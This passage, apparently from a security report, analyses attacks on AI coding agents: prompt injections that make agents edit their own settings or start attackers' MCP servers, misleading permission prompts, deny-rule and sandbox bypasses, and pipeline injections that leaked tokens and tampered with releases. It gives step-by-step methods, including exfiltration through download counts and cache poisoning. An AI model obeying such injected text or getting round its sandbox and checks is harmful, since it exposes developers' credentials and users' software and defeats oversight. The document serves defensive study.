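One fix is to switch the dangerous setting off each time the agent calls Git. In tests by grith, which sells a security layer for coding agents, this blocked the attack, but a widely recommended protection that Git introduced in 2022 did not. Git has other settings that start programs, though. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19590* describes a Codex Desktop flaw that let an attack use the setting for Git's own hooks, and Nizry had used the one for checking signatures. A vendor that disables these settings one at a time could miss one,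 like the programmers who tried to filter out dangerous database names. It would be safer not to call Git in a folder until the user has trusted it, and then to run Git inside the sandbox.

This kind of flaw was known before 2026. Nizry notes that the same Git behavior had bypassed the trust dialogs of Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors until their makers fixed it in versions from around the end of 2021. Anthropic had to fix the startup flaw twice. The Hacker News reports that version 2.0.34 removed the behavior in November 2025, and that Manifold found it again in a version from June 2026. Anthropic would probably have caught the second occurrence before release with an automated test that started the agent in a malicious folder and failed if anything ran.

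### When the agent edits its own settings

Settings files can also let an attacker use a prompt injection to run commands. Many agents are allowed to edit project files without asking, since editing files is most of their work. If one of those files determines which programs start, the attacker can run commands by having the agent edit it. This doesn't require the shell tool, so the developer never sees that tool's permission prompt.

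The researcher Ari Marzouk spent about six months looking for combinations of this kind and reported more than 30 flaws in over ten products, under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) lists Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot and Zed among them, and says 24 of the flaws had CVE numbers. The attacks combined a prompt injection with a legitimate feature of the editor, and every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable to some of them. Marzouk thinks vendors overlooked the editor underneath the agent. Its features had seemed safe for years because a person decided when to change a settings file, but they were no longer safe once an agent could change one after reading a web page.

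AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) says that the file-writing tool in Kiro, Amazon's editor, could write to files that lead to code execution, including the editor's task file. An attacker's text could make the agent add a task, which the editor would run the next time someone opened the folder. AWS restricted the tool in version 0.11. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) scores the flaw 8.8 under CVSS version 3.

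Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, describes a separate flaw in the same product:

1. The developer asks Kiro to fetch a web page and approves the request.
2. The page contains instructions in tiny white text, which a person cannot see but the model receives.
3. Kiro adds an MCP server to the settings file in the developer's home folder, without asking.
4. Kiro reloads the file and starts the "server", which is the attacker's program.

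Kiro sometimes displayed a warning that the MCP configuration had changed, but it reloaded the file whatever the user answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts. In the demonstration, the developer's request told Kiro to follow the instructions on the page, which made the attack easier. AWS fixed the flaw by April 2026 and did not issue a CVE, so CVE counts do not include it.

A similar problem had already affected Kiro in 2025. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that the agent could change the list of commands that needed no approval, and could add MCP servers through a settings file in the project. Fishbein's attack used the equivalent file in the home folder. That file lacked the protection Kiro gave other paths, and protecting paths one at a time leaves the agent free to use any that were missed.

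MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* describes a variant in Codex, where a misled agent could use a Git command to change Codex's configuration without approval, causing Codex to later start an attacker's MCP server. On macOS and Linux, the default sandbox can still prevent writes outside permitted folders, even when Codex doesn't ask for permission.

### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

In 2026, Adversa, a firm that sells AI security services, reported another attack on Claude Code. A project defined an MCP server and approved it in its own settings, and the server started as soon as the user trusted the folder. Anthropic declined to treat this as a flaw because, in its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to the whole configuration inside it. By contrast, CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because the program started before the user had answered whether to trust the folder.

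Cursor has made a similar argument, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. Manifold found that when Cursor's command-line agent created a separate copy of a project to work in, it ran setup commands from the project before asking whether the user trusted it. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the user had switched it on. Cursor moved them behind the trust prompt within three days, then closed the report as having no security impact, partly because the victim must first clone or open an attacker's project. Manifold replied that cloning projects is what the product is for. Cursor published no advisory, and the commands still ran outside the sandbox after the fix.

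The vendors' argument has some force. In the bug fix, the agent runs the project's tests, which are programs. A developer who asks an agent to work on a stranger's project will often run the stranger's code within minutes, even without a hook. A vendor can't make that safe by adding a question about MCP servers.

But many people open a project to find out whether it is safe, and the trust question comes before they have looked. Inspecting the folder by hand first is unreliable. Datadog's researchers list hooks, skills, MCP servers, editor tasks, environment variables and ordinary programs among the things to check, and a reviewer who overlooks one may miss the attack. They offer a search command for suspicious settings but warn that an empty result does not prove a project safe.

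Vague trust dialogs make it harder for users to judge the risk. Adversa found that an earlier Claude Code dialog included a warning that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and an option to trust the folder with MCP disabled. The version Adversa tested in 2026 contained the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and no mention of MCP. GitHub's Copilot CLI dialog was equally vague. Cursor's included a warning about MCP servers, and Gemini CLI's listed them by name. All four dialogs defaulted to yes, so pressing Enter once was enough to trust the project.

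Claude Code is stricter when a project setting tries to switch off permission prompts, showing a red warning whose default answer is to exit. Adversa argues that starting an arbitrary program is more dangerous and deserves at least the same warning. Anthropic replies that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some kinds of session skip it.

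Anthropic can reasonably say that a program doesn't bypass the trust dialog if it starts after the user accepts. But Anthropic also writes the dialog's question and chooses the default answer, so it shares responsibility for what users think they are accepting. Gemini CLI's list shows that a vendor can tell users more and still keep shared settings.

### A rule for files that change an agent's authority

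These cases suggest that a file which can start a program or widen an agent's permissions should have no effect until the user has approved its exact contents, and that the agent should not be able to change or approve the file.

Parts of this rule are already in use. Zed, a code editor, holds back a project's settings, language servers and MCP servers until the user trusts the folder. Codex asks separately about hooks. Datadog explains that Codex computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that version. If an update changes the definition, Codex asks again, so a previously harmless project can't silently add a new hook. However, the hash doesn't cover a script that the hook calls, so an attacker can change the script without triggering another review.

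According to its documentation as of October 2025, Cursor required approval before the agent changed its configuration files. The documentation also warned that a program that reloads files automatically may act on a change before the user has reviewed it. So either the user must approve a change before the agent writes it, or the harness must keep using the old settings until the user accepts the new ones. The harness must also check which file a write will actually change. Adversa describes an attack in which a seemingly ordinary file copy changed the agent's settings through a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location.

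Adversa recommends that the harness accept the most dangerous settings only from the user's or an administrator's configuration, never from project files. A team would then have to opt in once on each machine, which is far less trouble than a stolen cloud account.

No vendor can list every file that might start a program, because any tool can give its own meaning to a setting. Datadog therefore advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Extra approvals also annoy people who only want their project to start. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, a user complains that the editor now requires approval for setup commands that used to run automatically.

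## Permission prompts, command checks and sandboxes

Once a developer has trusted a project and the agent is working, three defenses can still block or limit a harmful tool call. The harness can ask the developer for permission, it can check the text of the command, and the operating system can restrict what the resulting process may do. In the login bug example, any of these might stop the command that installs the thief's package.

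### Asking the user

A developer who answers a permission prompt often has information that no software has, such as whether anyone agreed to change the production database today. But the prompt shows the action and not its consequences, so an install command looks the same whether or not the package's publisher is malicious.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. High approval rates don't prove that users are careless, since most commands that an agent proposes are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some dialogs, although many of those plans were probably just bad.

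To test people's attention, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

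Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so the comparison deserves some suspicion. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code or passwords of their own to lose, so people may be more careful on their own machines. But that doesn't explain the decline during a session, and users' settings suggest that they are tired of prompts too. 62% have at some point switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the task as a whole instead of each step.

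One remedy is to show fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because commands inside the sandbox can run without approval. A developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see 8. Those eight would still be a weak defence, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

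### A prompt that names the wrong file

Even a careful developer can judge only what the permission prompt shows. *GhostApproval*, published by the security firm Wiz in July 2026, describes a flaw in six coding assistants that could make an agent change a file other than the one shown on screen.

The attack uses a symbolic link in a malicious project. The link has the name of a harmless settings file but points to a sensitive file in the developer's home folder, such as the list of keys that allow login to the machine. The project's README includes an instruction to add a line to the "settings file". When the developer asks the agent to follow the README, the agent writes the line to the sensitive file instead, and the attacker can then log in without a password.

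| Assistant | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the harmless file name | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | A proposed edit to the harmless file | Fixed the flaw |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's path | Fixed the flaw |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the agent had written the file | Fixed the flaw |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the agent had written the file | Acknowledged the report |
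| Augment | No prompt at all | Acknowledged the report |

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning included the fact that project_settings.json was a link to a shell configuration file, but the permission prompt read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?"

Anthropic considered the attack outside its threat model because the developer had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Anthropic makes the same argument about project settings, but it is weaker here because a developer who read every word of the prompt would still have approved the wrong change.

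Anthropic and Wiz also give different accounts of when the fix shipped. Anthropic told Wiz that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, and says the warning is present from version 2.1.173. Perhaps the original warning didn't cover Wiz's case.

This can be fixed in the harness, without a better model. The harness can follow the link before it builds the prompt, show the real destination, flag any destination outside the project, and write nothing until the user answers. Wiz, which sells software that detects the attack, recommends these steps. Even an accurate prompt won't protect a user who approves it without reading it.

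### Checking the command's text

If the harness prompts the user less often, software has to make more of the decisions. The simplest check compares each command with the user's lists of blocked and approved commands. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules. The web shop might deny every command that starts with "git push" to keep the agent from publishing code.

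The filter works on the text that the model wrote, but the shell transforms this text before running anything. It fills in variables, replaces wildcards with file names, and runs commands nested inside other commands. The program that finally starts then interprets its arguments in its own way, often with the help of a configuration file. To judge a command correctly, the filter would have to predict all of this. The documentation that Anthropic provides for Claude Code's rules covers several cases in which a simple filter gets it wrong:

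| What the command contains | What can happen |
|---|---|
| An extra option between "git" and "push" | Git publishes the code, although the deny rule doesn't match |
| A variable instead of a web address | The shell fills in an address that the filter never checked |
| A wildcard instead of file names | A file whose name looks like an option changes what the program does |
| An approved tool that starts other programs | The tool runs a program that nobody approved |

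Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for limits that must be enforced. A filter is safer if it blocks any command it can't fully interpret, or at least prompts the user for approval. Claude Code now prompts for commands that it can't parse or that are longer than 10,000 characters.

Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that an earlier version of Claude Code stopped applying deny rules to commands with more than 50 parts. In Adversa's test, a rule prohibited curl, a program that transfers data over the network. Claude Code refused to run curl by itself, but when the researchers put 50 commands that do nothing in front of it, Claude Code asked the user for permission to run the whole sequence.

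Anthropic had introduced the limit because checking every part of a long command froze the interface. According to a comment in the code, legitimate commands don't have that many parts. That assumption was reasonable for commands typed by people, but a malicious project can contain build instructions that lead an agent to write a much longer one.

Adversa AI calls the failure silent, which is too strong for an interactive session, since the prompt showed that the command had too many parts to check individually. But it didn't show that a deny rule applied, and asking is a poor substitute for refusing when users approve 97% of prompts. Adversa also blames the cost of AI tokens, which is doubtful because matching a command against deny rules requires no language model, and Adversa itself says the matching takes little computation. It recommended checking every part against the deny rules first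 and limiting only the slower analysis. Anthropic appears to have fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, in early April 2026. Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent in build pipelines, has also had command-check failures.

Lists of safe commands have the opposite problem, because they can let a dangerous command run without the user's approval. Codex treated "git show", which normally just displays a past change, as safe. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Codex approved the command by name without checking its arguments or accounting for Git's side effects, so an attacker could use "git show" to run code. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0. The researchers work for Pillar, which sells security software for coding agents.

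### Using a model to check commands

A classifier can assess commands more flexibly than a list of rules can. In auto mode, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Text in a customer's bug report therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

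In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks and measured a 12% miss rate, which fell to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier.

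Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. Trajectory ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. In Codex's equivalent mode, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

This test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Even with auto mode off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to block. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, so they weren't adapted to the classifier. Anthropic reports that on another benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but 5–6% of attacks succeeded after 100 adaptive attempts.

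A classifier that compares actions with the user's request also fails when an attacker manipulates the request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to give Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. The user had apparently asked for this, so the classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

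### Restricting the process

A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is worded. When a process tries to open a file or connect to a server, the operating system blocks the attempt unless the process has permission. The same limits apply to every program that the command starts. Claude Code sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read files and write inside the project folder, but they cannot reach the network. A proxy outside the sandbox can allow connections to domains the user has approved. Anthropic emphasizes that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network. In the login bug, the thief's package might still read the cloud credentials but could not send them out. If it could write anywhere, though, it could change a program that runs outside the sandbox and use that program to reach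 the internet.

The operating system can check where a connection goes but not what it is for. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to connect to Anthropic's servers. Outside researchers showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's API key could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the files went to an approved domain. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session's own credentials, and now advises treating an approved domain as permission to use every function available there.

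### DuneSlide: letting the model move the boundary

The protection a sandbox gives also depends on who sets its limits. Cursor 2 ran terminal commands in a sandbox by default, without asking the user. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws in Cursor that let a prompt injection escape this sandbox. The attacker's text could arrive in a web search result or through an ordinary MCP server.

CVE-2026-50548 was a flaw in how Cursor's sandbox handled the working directory, the folder in which a command runs. The sandbox let commands write to this folder, but the model could set the folder in its tool call, and Cursor didn't check that it was part of the project. A misled model could therefore give itself write access to other parts of the machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) rates the flaw critical.

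CVE-2026-50549 was a flaw in how Cursor handled symbolic links. Before writing a file, Cursor followed any links to find the file's real location. If that failed, for example because the destination didn't exist yet, Cursor used the link's own location, which was inside the project, and allowed the write. The agent could deliberately create a link that Cursor couldn't follow.

Both flaws let an attacker overwrite the helper program that enforces Cursor's sandbox, and then commands ran without restrictions. To prevent this, the harness must set the boundary itself and refuse to write when it can't determine where a file really is. Claude Code's limit of 50 parts involved a similar mistake, since an incomplete check led to a more permissive result.

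Cursor first rejected the reports, saying its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers. Its security team reopened them three days later, and version 3.0 fixed both flaws in April 2026. Sources link CVE-2026-50549 to two different attacks. Wiz lists it for GhostApproval in Cursor, where the developer approved a misleading edit, but the description in Debian's *CVE-2026-50549* matches Ravia's attack, in which Cursor asked for no approval.

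### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A sandboxed agent can obey every restriction and still cause a program outside the sandbox to run the attacker's code. Modern editors constantly scan project folders, look for programming tools and run tasks. If they do this outside the sandbox, they may execute what the agent wrote inside it.

Cohen and colleagues found seven ways around the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity, including the "git show" flaw. In most of them, the agent used a program outside the sandbox:

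| Product | What the agent did | What happened outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Changed the project's copy of Python | An editor extension ran it while looking for Python installations |
| Cursor | Stored Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | The editor's Git extension ran a command from them |
| Cursor | Added a hook to the project | Cursor ran the hook |
| Antigravity | Added an editor task | The editor ran the task later |
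| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Sent requests to Docker, a program that manages containers | Docker carried them out with its own, higher privileges |

The remaining flaw was in Antigravity's sandbox on macOS. Its rules allowed everything they didn't specifically block, and the researchers found system features that Google had not blocked. If a sandbox blocks everything by default, a forgotten rule is more likely to break a feature than to create a security hole.

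Pillar reports fixes for every flaw except the two in Antigravity. Google accepted those as valid vulnerabilities but gave them lower priority because it considered them difficult to exploit.

Besides requiring approval for files that can start programs, vendors could run the helpers under the same restrictions as the agent. Access to Docker and similar services needs its own limits. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent which can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". Their claim is accurate for an agent that shares a folder with an ordinary editor, but it is too broad. An agent in a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials can't reach the developer's own tools until someone copies its files back.

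### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a web page or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. According to KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), each of these browsers had abilities that an ordinary browser would never give a web page.

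The effects differed between products. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a single file could read the developer's whole disk in Visual Studio Code and Codex, and that both flaws were still unpatched at publication. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) adds that malicious pages could steal credentials and get agents to disable their own safeguards.

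A sandbox around shell commands does not automatically cover the application's own browser. Vendors can restore the usual separation between web pages and local files, but they also have to check which other parts of the application can act for the agent.

### What each barrier guarantees and costs

Once an attacker has misled the model, only a sandbox can guarantee that a process won't write outside permitted folders or connect to addresses that aren't permitted, whatever command the model produces. A permission prompt depends on a person's attention, and a classifier's judgment is probabilistic. Rules depend on the wording of a command, so a deny rule can reliably block the exact form it describes, but an attacker can usually choose another.

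The sandbox's guarantee holds only if the operating system enforces the limits correctly and the harness sets them without relying on the model. All of the agent's tools must also be inside the sandbox, no program outside it may run files from inside without a check, and the approved domains must not offer a way to steal data.

The operating system has been the most dependable part of the sandbox. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation components in its products held, while its own additions, such as the proxy in Cowork, failed. DuneSlide and most of Pillar's findings likewise exploited the rules and programs around the sandbox without breaking the operating system's enforcement.

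Permission prompts are easy to add but interrupt the developer all day. Rules need maintenance, and strict ones block legitimate work. A classifier causes fewer interruptions but uses extra computing power and sometimes blocks a harmless action. With a sandbox, the developer has to configure access whenever a task needs something new, such as a database for the web shop's tests or the network for installing a package. Claude Code can also run a command outside its sandbox when a task needs it, but a misleading instruction or a careless approval can then remove the protection.

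A virtual machine provides stronger isolation but has more drawbacks. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent in one, and whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and ran only code inside it, so that Claude could still help when something went wrong. It moved local MCP servers out as well, because they were hard to audit inside and some had to reach databases or other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine therefore no longer limits what those servers can do.

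## Agents in build pipelines, including their vendors' own

A build pipeline is an automated service that tests, reviews or publishes code, often with access to secret credentials. Many projects now run a coding agent in their pipeline. The web shop might use one to read every new issue and attach a label such as "bug" or "billing". Nobody watches this agent while it works, so nobody can answer a permission prompt or notice an odd command.

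### What changes when the agent runs unattended

GitHub, which hosts most of the projects in this section, runs pipelines through a service called GitHub Actions. A project's workflow file lists the steps to run after an event, such as someone opening an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). When the event occurs, GitHub runs the steps on a machine, usually a temporary one. Microsoft (2026) lists what such a machine may hold, including a GitHub token for the project, cloud credentials, keys for outside services and tokens for publishing packages.

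Unlike an ordinary workflow, which follows a fixed script, an agent chooses its next step after reading the issue. On a public project, that issue may come from a stranger, who can then start the agent and write part of its input. A thief who targets the web shop therefore no longer needs to wait for a developer to request a bug fix. Someone also has to approve the agent's tools in advance.

GitHub already guarded against a similar danger. When a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of a project, the usual trigger runs the workflow without the project's secrets. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* explains that a different trigger, pull_request_target, does supply them. An AI reviewer needs at least a key for the model it calls, so developers have a reason to choose the riskier trigger.

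### How an issue title led to a tampered package

Attackers have already used this weakness to tamper with published software. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used Claude Code to sort new issues. In February 2026 someone opened an issue whose title contained instructions for the model. According to Tenki, which sells an AI code reviewer, the attackers obtained Cline's publishing token for npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. They then published an unauthorized version of Cline, 2.3.0, which installed another AI agent that users hadn't asked for.

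The case, known as Clinejection, did little damage because the extra agent the attackers chose to install wasn't malicious and the release was available for less than eight hours. With the same token, they could have published a program that steals credentials from everyone who updated.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) traces the attack to a misconfiguration similar to one RyotaK had reported to Anthropic a month earlier. Anthropic packages Claude Code for pipelines as a GitHub action. By default, the action accepts requests only from people who are allowed to change the project's code. One setting opens it to everyone, and the documentation marks that setting as risky. But Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues used the setting, and many projects copied the example.

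The documentation advised combining the setting with very limited permissions, such as permission to edit issues and nothing else. RyotaK described how an attacker could still gain control of the code:

1. The attacker opens an issue, which starts the sorting workflow. Text in the issue leads Claude to include the workflow's GitHub token in a public summary of the run.
2. The attacker waits for one of the project's developers to open an issue that asks Claude for help, then uses the stolen token to edit it before Claude reads it.
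3. A more privileged workflow starts, because a trusted person opened the issue. Claude reads the attacker's words and leaks the credentials with which that workflow obtains write access to the code.

The privileged workflow checked who had opened the issue but not who had edited it. Anthropic's action now ignores text edited after the workflow started and no longer posts the public summary by default.

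The default restriction was also flawed because it let every GitHub App through, on the assumption that a project's administrators had installed it. A GitHub App is an automated account that anyone can create, and it can open issues in any public project. The repository in which Anthropic develops the action ran a workflow with this flaw, so an attacker could have altered the action itself and reached every project that uses it. Anthropic fixed the check in January 2026, four days after RyotaK's report. By June, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

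### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The name plays on "command and control", the outside server from which intruders usually direct an attack. Guan didn't need one, because the instructions arrived and the stolen secrets left through GitHub.

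A malicious instruction in a pull request title was enough to make Claude Code Security Review post its own API key as a comment. Gemini CLI Action took somewhat more effort. In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reproduces, the attacker starts with an issue title and follows it with increasingly forceful instructions until the agent publicly posts its Gemini key.

GitHub had protected its Copilot agent more thoroughly. Besides defences in the model and the prompt, it filtered secrets out of the agent's environment, scanned for leaked secrets and used a network firewall. Guan bypassed all of them. The firewall must let the agent reach GitHub to deliver its work, and VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* notes that secrets could leave in an ordinary comment or code commit.

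Scanners look for known patterns, so they can miss a secret that has been altered. In Microsoft's test of Claude Code's GitHub action, the injected text presented the task as a compliance review and had the model shorten the API key before printing it. Neither the model's training nor GitHub's scanner stopped the leak, and the attacker could easily restore the missing characters.

Anthropic had warned that Claude Code Security Review was not hardened against prompt injection. The warning was accurate, but the weakness limits the product considerably. Maintainers most need security review for code from people they don't know, and the reviewer isn't protected against attacks from those people.

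Microsoft also found a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub action. The action ran shell commands in a sandbox without the workflow's secrets, but it ran its file-reading tool in the main process, which had them. Linux lets a process read its own environment variables as if they were a file, so a misled agent could open that file and find the API key. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft reported the flaw.

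Microsoft started this research after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories. In one, a supposed feature request led an AI bot to propose adding a hidden script to a documentation site to steal visitors' login tokens. The attempt targeted a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was testing which injection texts worked. The script could have run only if someone had accepted the change.

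### Three vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of the security firm Novee tested the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories, with default settings. The vendors therefore could not blame the failures on a customer's workflow setup, as they often can. Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes the mistake the products had in common. One part of the product marked something as safe, and another part relied on that label while holding more power than the original decision had allowed for.

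Anthropic patched Claude Code three times over about three months. After each of the first two patches, Meged found another way to get the secrets.

| What Claude Code treated as safe | How Meged exploited it | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Git commands that had passed 23 checks for dangerous shell syntax | A Git option whose value names a program, which Git then runs | Removed most shell commands, including the one for publishing code |
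| More than 40 commands that only read data | A command missing from the separate list of those confined to the project folder, with the public run summary as the way out | Closed off the summary |
| Web requests to about 98 well-known sites | Requests that changed public download counts on one of those sites | Fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163 |

The checks on Git commands correctly found no dangerous syntax but, like other filters that check only a command's text, didn't account for what Git does with that option. Meged says Anthropic at first considered the unrestricted file reading outside its threat model, because it had never intended the list as a security barrier, but said it would be interested in a way to get the data out.

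Meged found a way to leak secrets through the public download counts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Claude Code could open pages there without asking for permission, so that it could look up documentation. These requests don't upload anything, but Hugging Face counts each request for a certain file as a download. Anyone can publish a model there, so an attacker could set up 64 models, one for each character that might occur in a secret, and have the agent request the model for each character in turn. A 100-character key would take only 100 requests, all to an approved site.

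That flaw is CVE-2026-54316. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* adds that these requests ignored the user's list of allowed tools, so configuring that list carefully would not have prevented them. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* dates Anthropic's advisory to 13 June 2026. According to the advisory's text in GitLab's database, automatic updates had already delivered the fix by then, but anyone who updates by hand had to install it. The CVE covers only the leak through download counts, not the two earlier attacks.

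Google used Gemini CLI to sort new issues in the tool's own repository, and the harness approved every tool call automatically. Google had removed the secrets from the environment of the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could read the environment of its parent, which still had them. Google had also listed the commands the agent could use, but Gemini CLI checked the list only when it registered its tools, not when it ran a command. A stranger could therefore steal the pipeline's secrets and gain write access to the project by opening a malicious issue.

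PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* explains that CVE-2026-12537 allowed a settings file in the repository to make Gemini CLI execute code before it had started its sandbox. This resembles the flaws in which project settings took effect before the tool asked whether to trust the project. In a pipeline, though, nobody is there to answer, so the vendor has to choose a default. If a workflow runs on code from a pull request, a default of "trusted" lets the stranger who wrote the code supply the settings too.

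Google rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible CVSS score. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google changed Gemini CLI's trust rules for non-interactive use, even though the change would break some existing workflows until their owners adjusted them. This is a better repair than blocking one more command because it removes the assumption behind the flaw.

Other researchers had also found flaws in the same repository. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, reports an earlier injection flaw, which Google patched within four days, and says that the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how a public issue led to editor access on a Google Cloud project. Like Meged's attack, Pillar's relied on a faulty list of permitted tools, so the two probably overlap and shouldn't count as entirely separate failures.

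**Codex.** OpenAI had already split its workflow for finding duplicate issues into stages. Codex first read a stranger's issue and classified it. Ordinary code then checked the classification, and a second Codex run acted on it with a GitHub token. But both runs used the same project folder. A malicious issue could make the first run write an AGENTS.md file there, which the second run would load as its instructions. The check between the runs couldn't catch this because it only examined the classification.

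OpenAI's response was consistent with the sandbox having worked as intended, since the agent had written only to a permitted folder. The company changed its own workflow, giving each run a separate job and a fresh copy of the project and making the sandbox read-only. It also documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. According to Underhill, the researchers warned that other organizations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Those organizations have to notice the problem and redesign their pipelines themselves.

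### From an issue to the next release of Codex

Separating those two runs did not secure OpenAI's other workflows. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe an attack through the workflow that suggests labels for new issues. They work for Depi, which sells software for finding such weaknesses, and published the paper in November with OpenAI's permission.

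Worty and Madder first used a malicious issue to run code inside Codex's sandbox. They escaped through debugging channels accessible in the machine's temporary folder, and used those channels to read secrets from a process's memory. They then turned to the cache, where workflows store files so that later runs don't have to build or download them again. An attacker who poisoned the cache could influence a workflow that had never read the malicious issue. They report that this gave them control over the pipeline that publishes OpenAI's official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month.

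This was a demonstration, and they did not distribute a tampered release. The attackers who targeted Cline, also through an issue, did publish one, although the software it installed was harmless. The two cases suggest that a leaked pipeline token can affect people outside the project, because a developer who never uses an agent can still install a package that an agent helped an attacker publish.

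### Vendor defaults and the limits of three cases

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each let a stranger's text influence an agent in a pipeline where an attacker could get at credentials. These vendors presumably understand their agents better than most customers do, so a warning in the documentation is unlikely to protect everyone else. Meged advises companies to "Read the defaults, not the documentation", and Anthropic's copied example shows why. People who want an agent to sort their issues will usually start from a file that already works.

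But Meged's success against all three products doesn't show how common these weaknesses are, because the sample was small and Meged chose prominent targets and kept looking for new attacks after each fix. The results also don't show which product is most secure. Claude Code has the longest list of bypasses partly because Meged returned to it after every patch, and Google's score of 10.0 reflects the potential effect of one attack, not the overall security of Gemini CLI.

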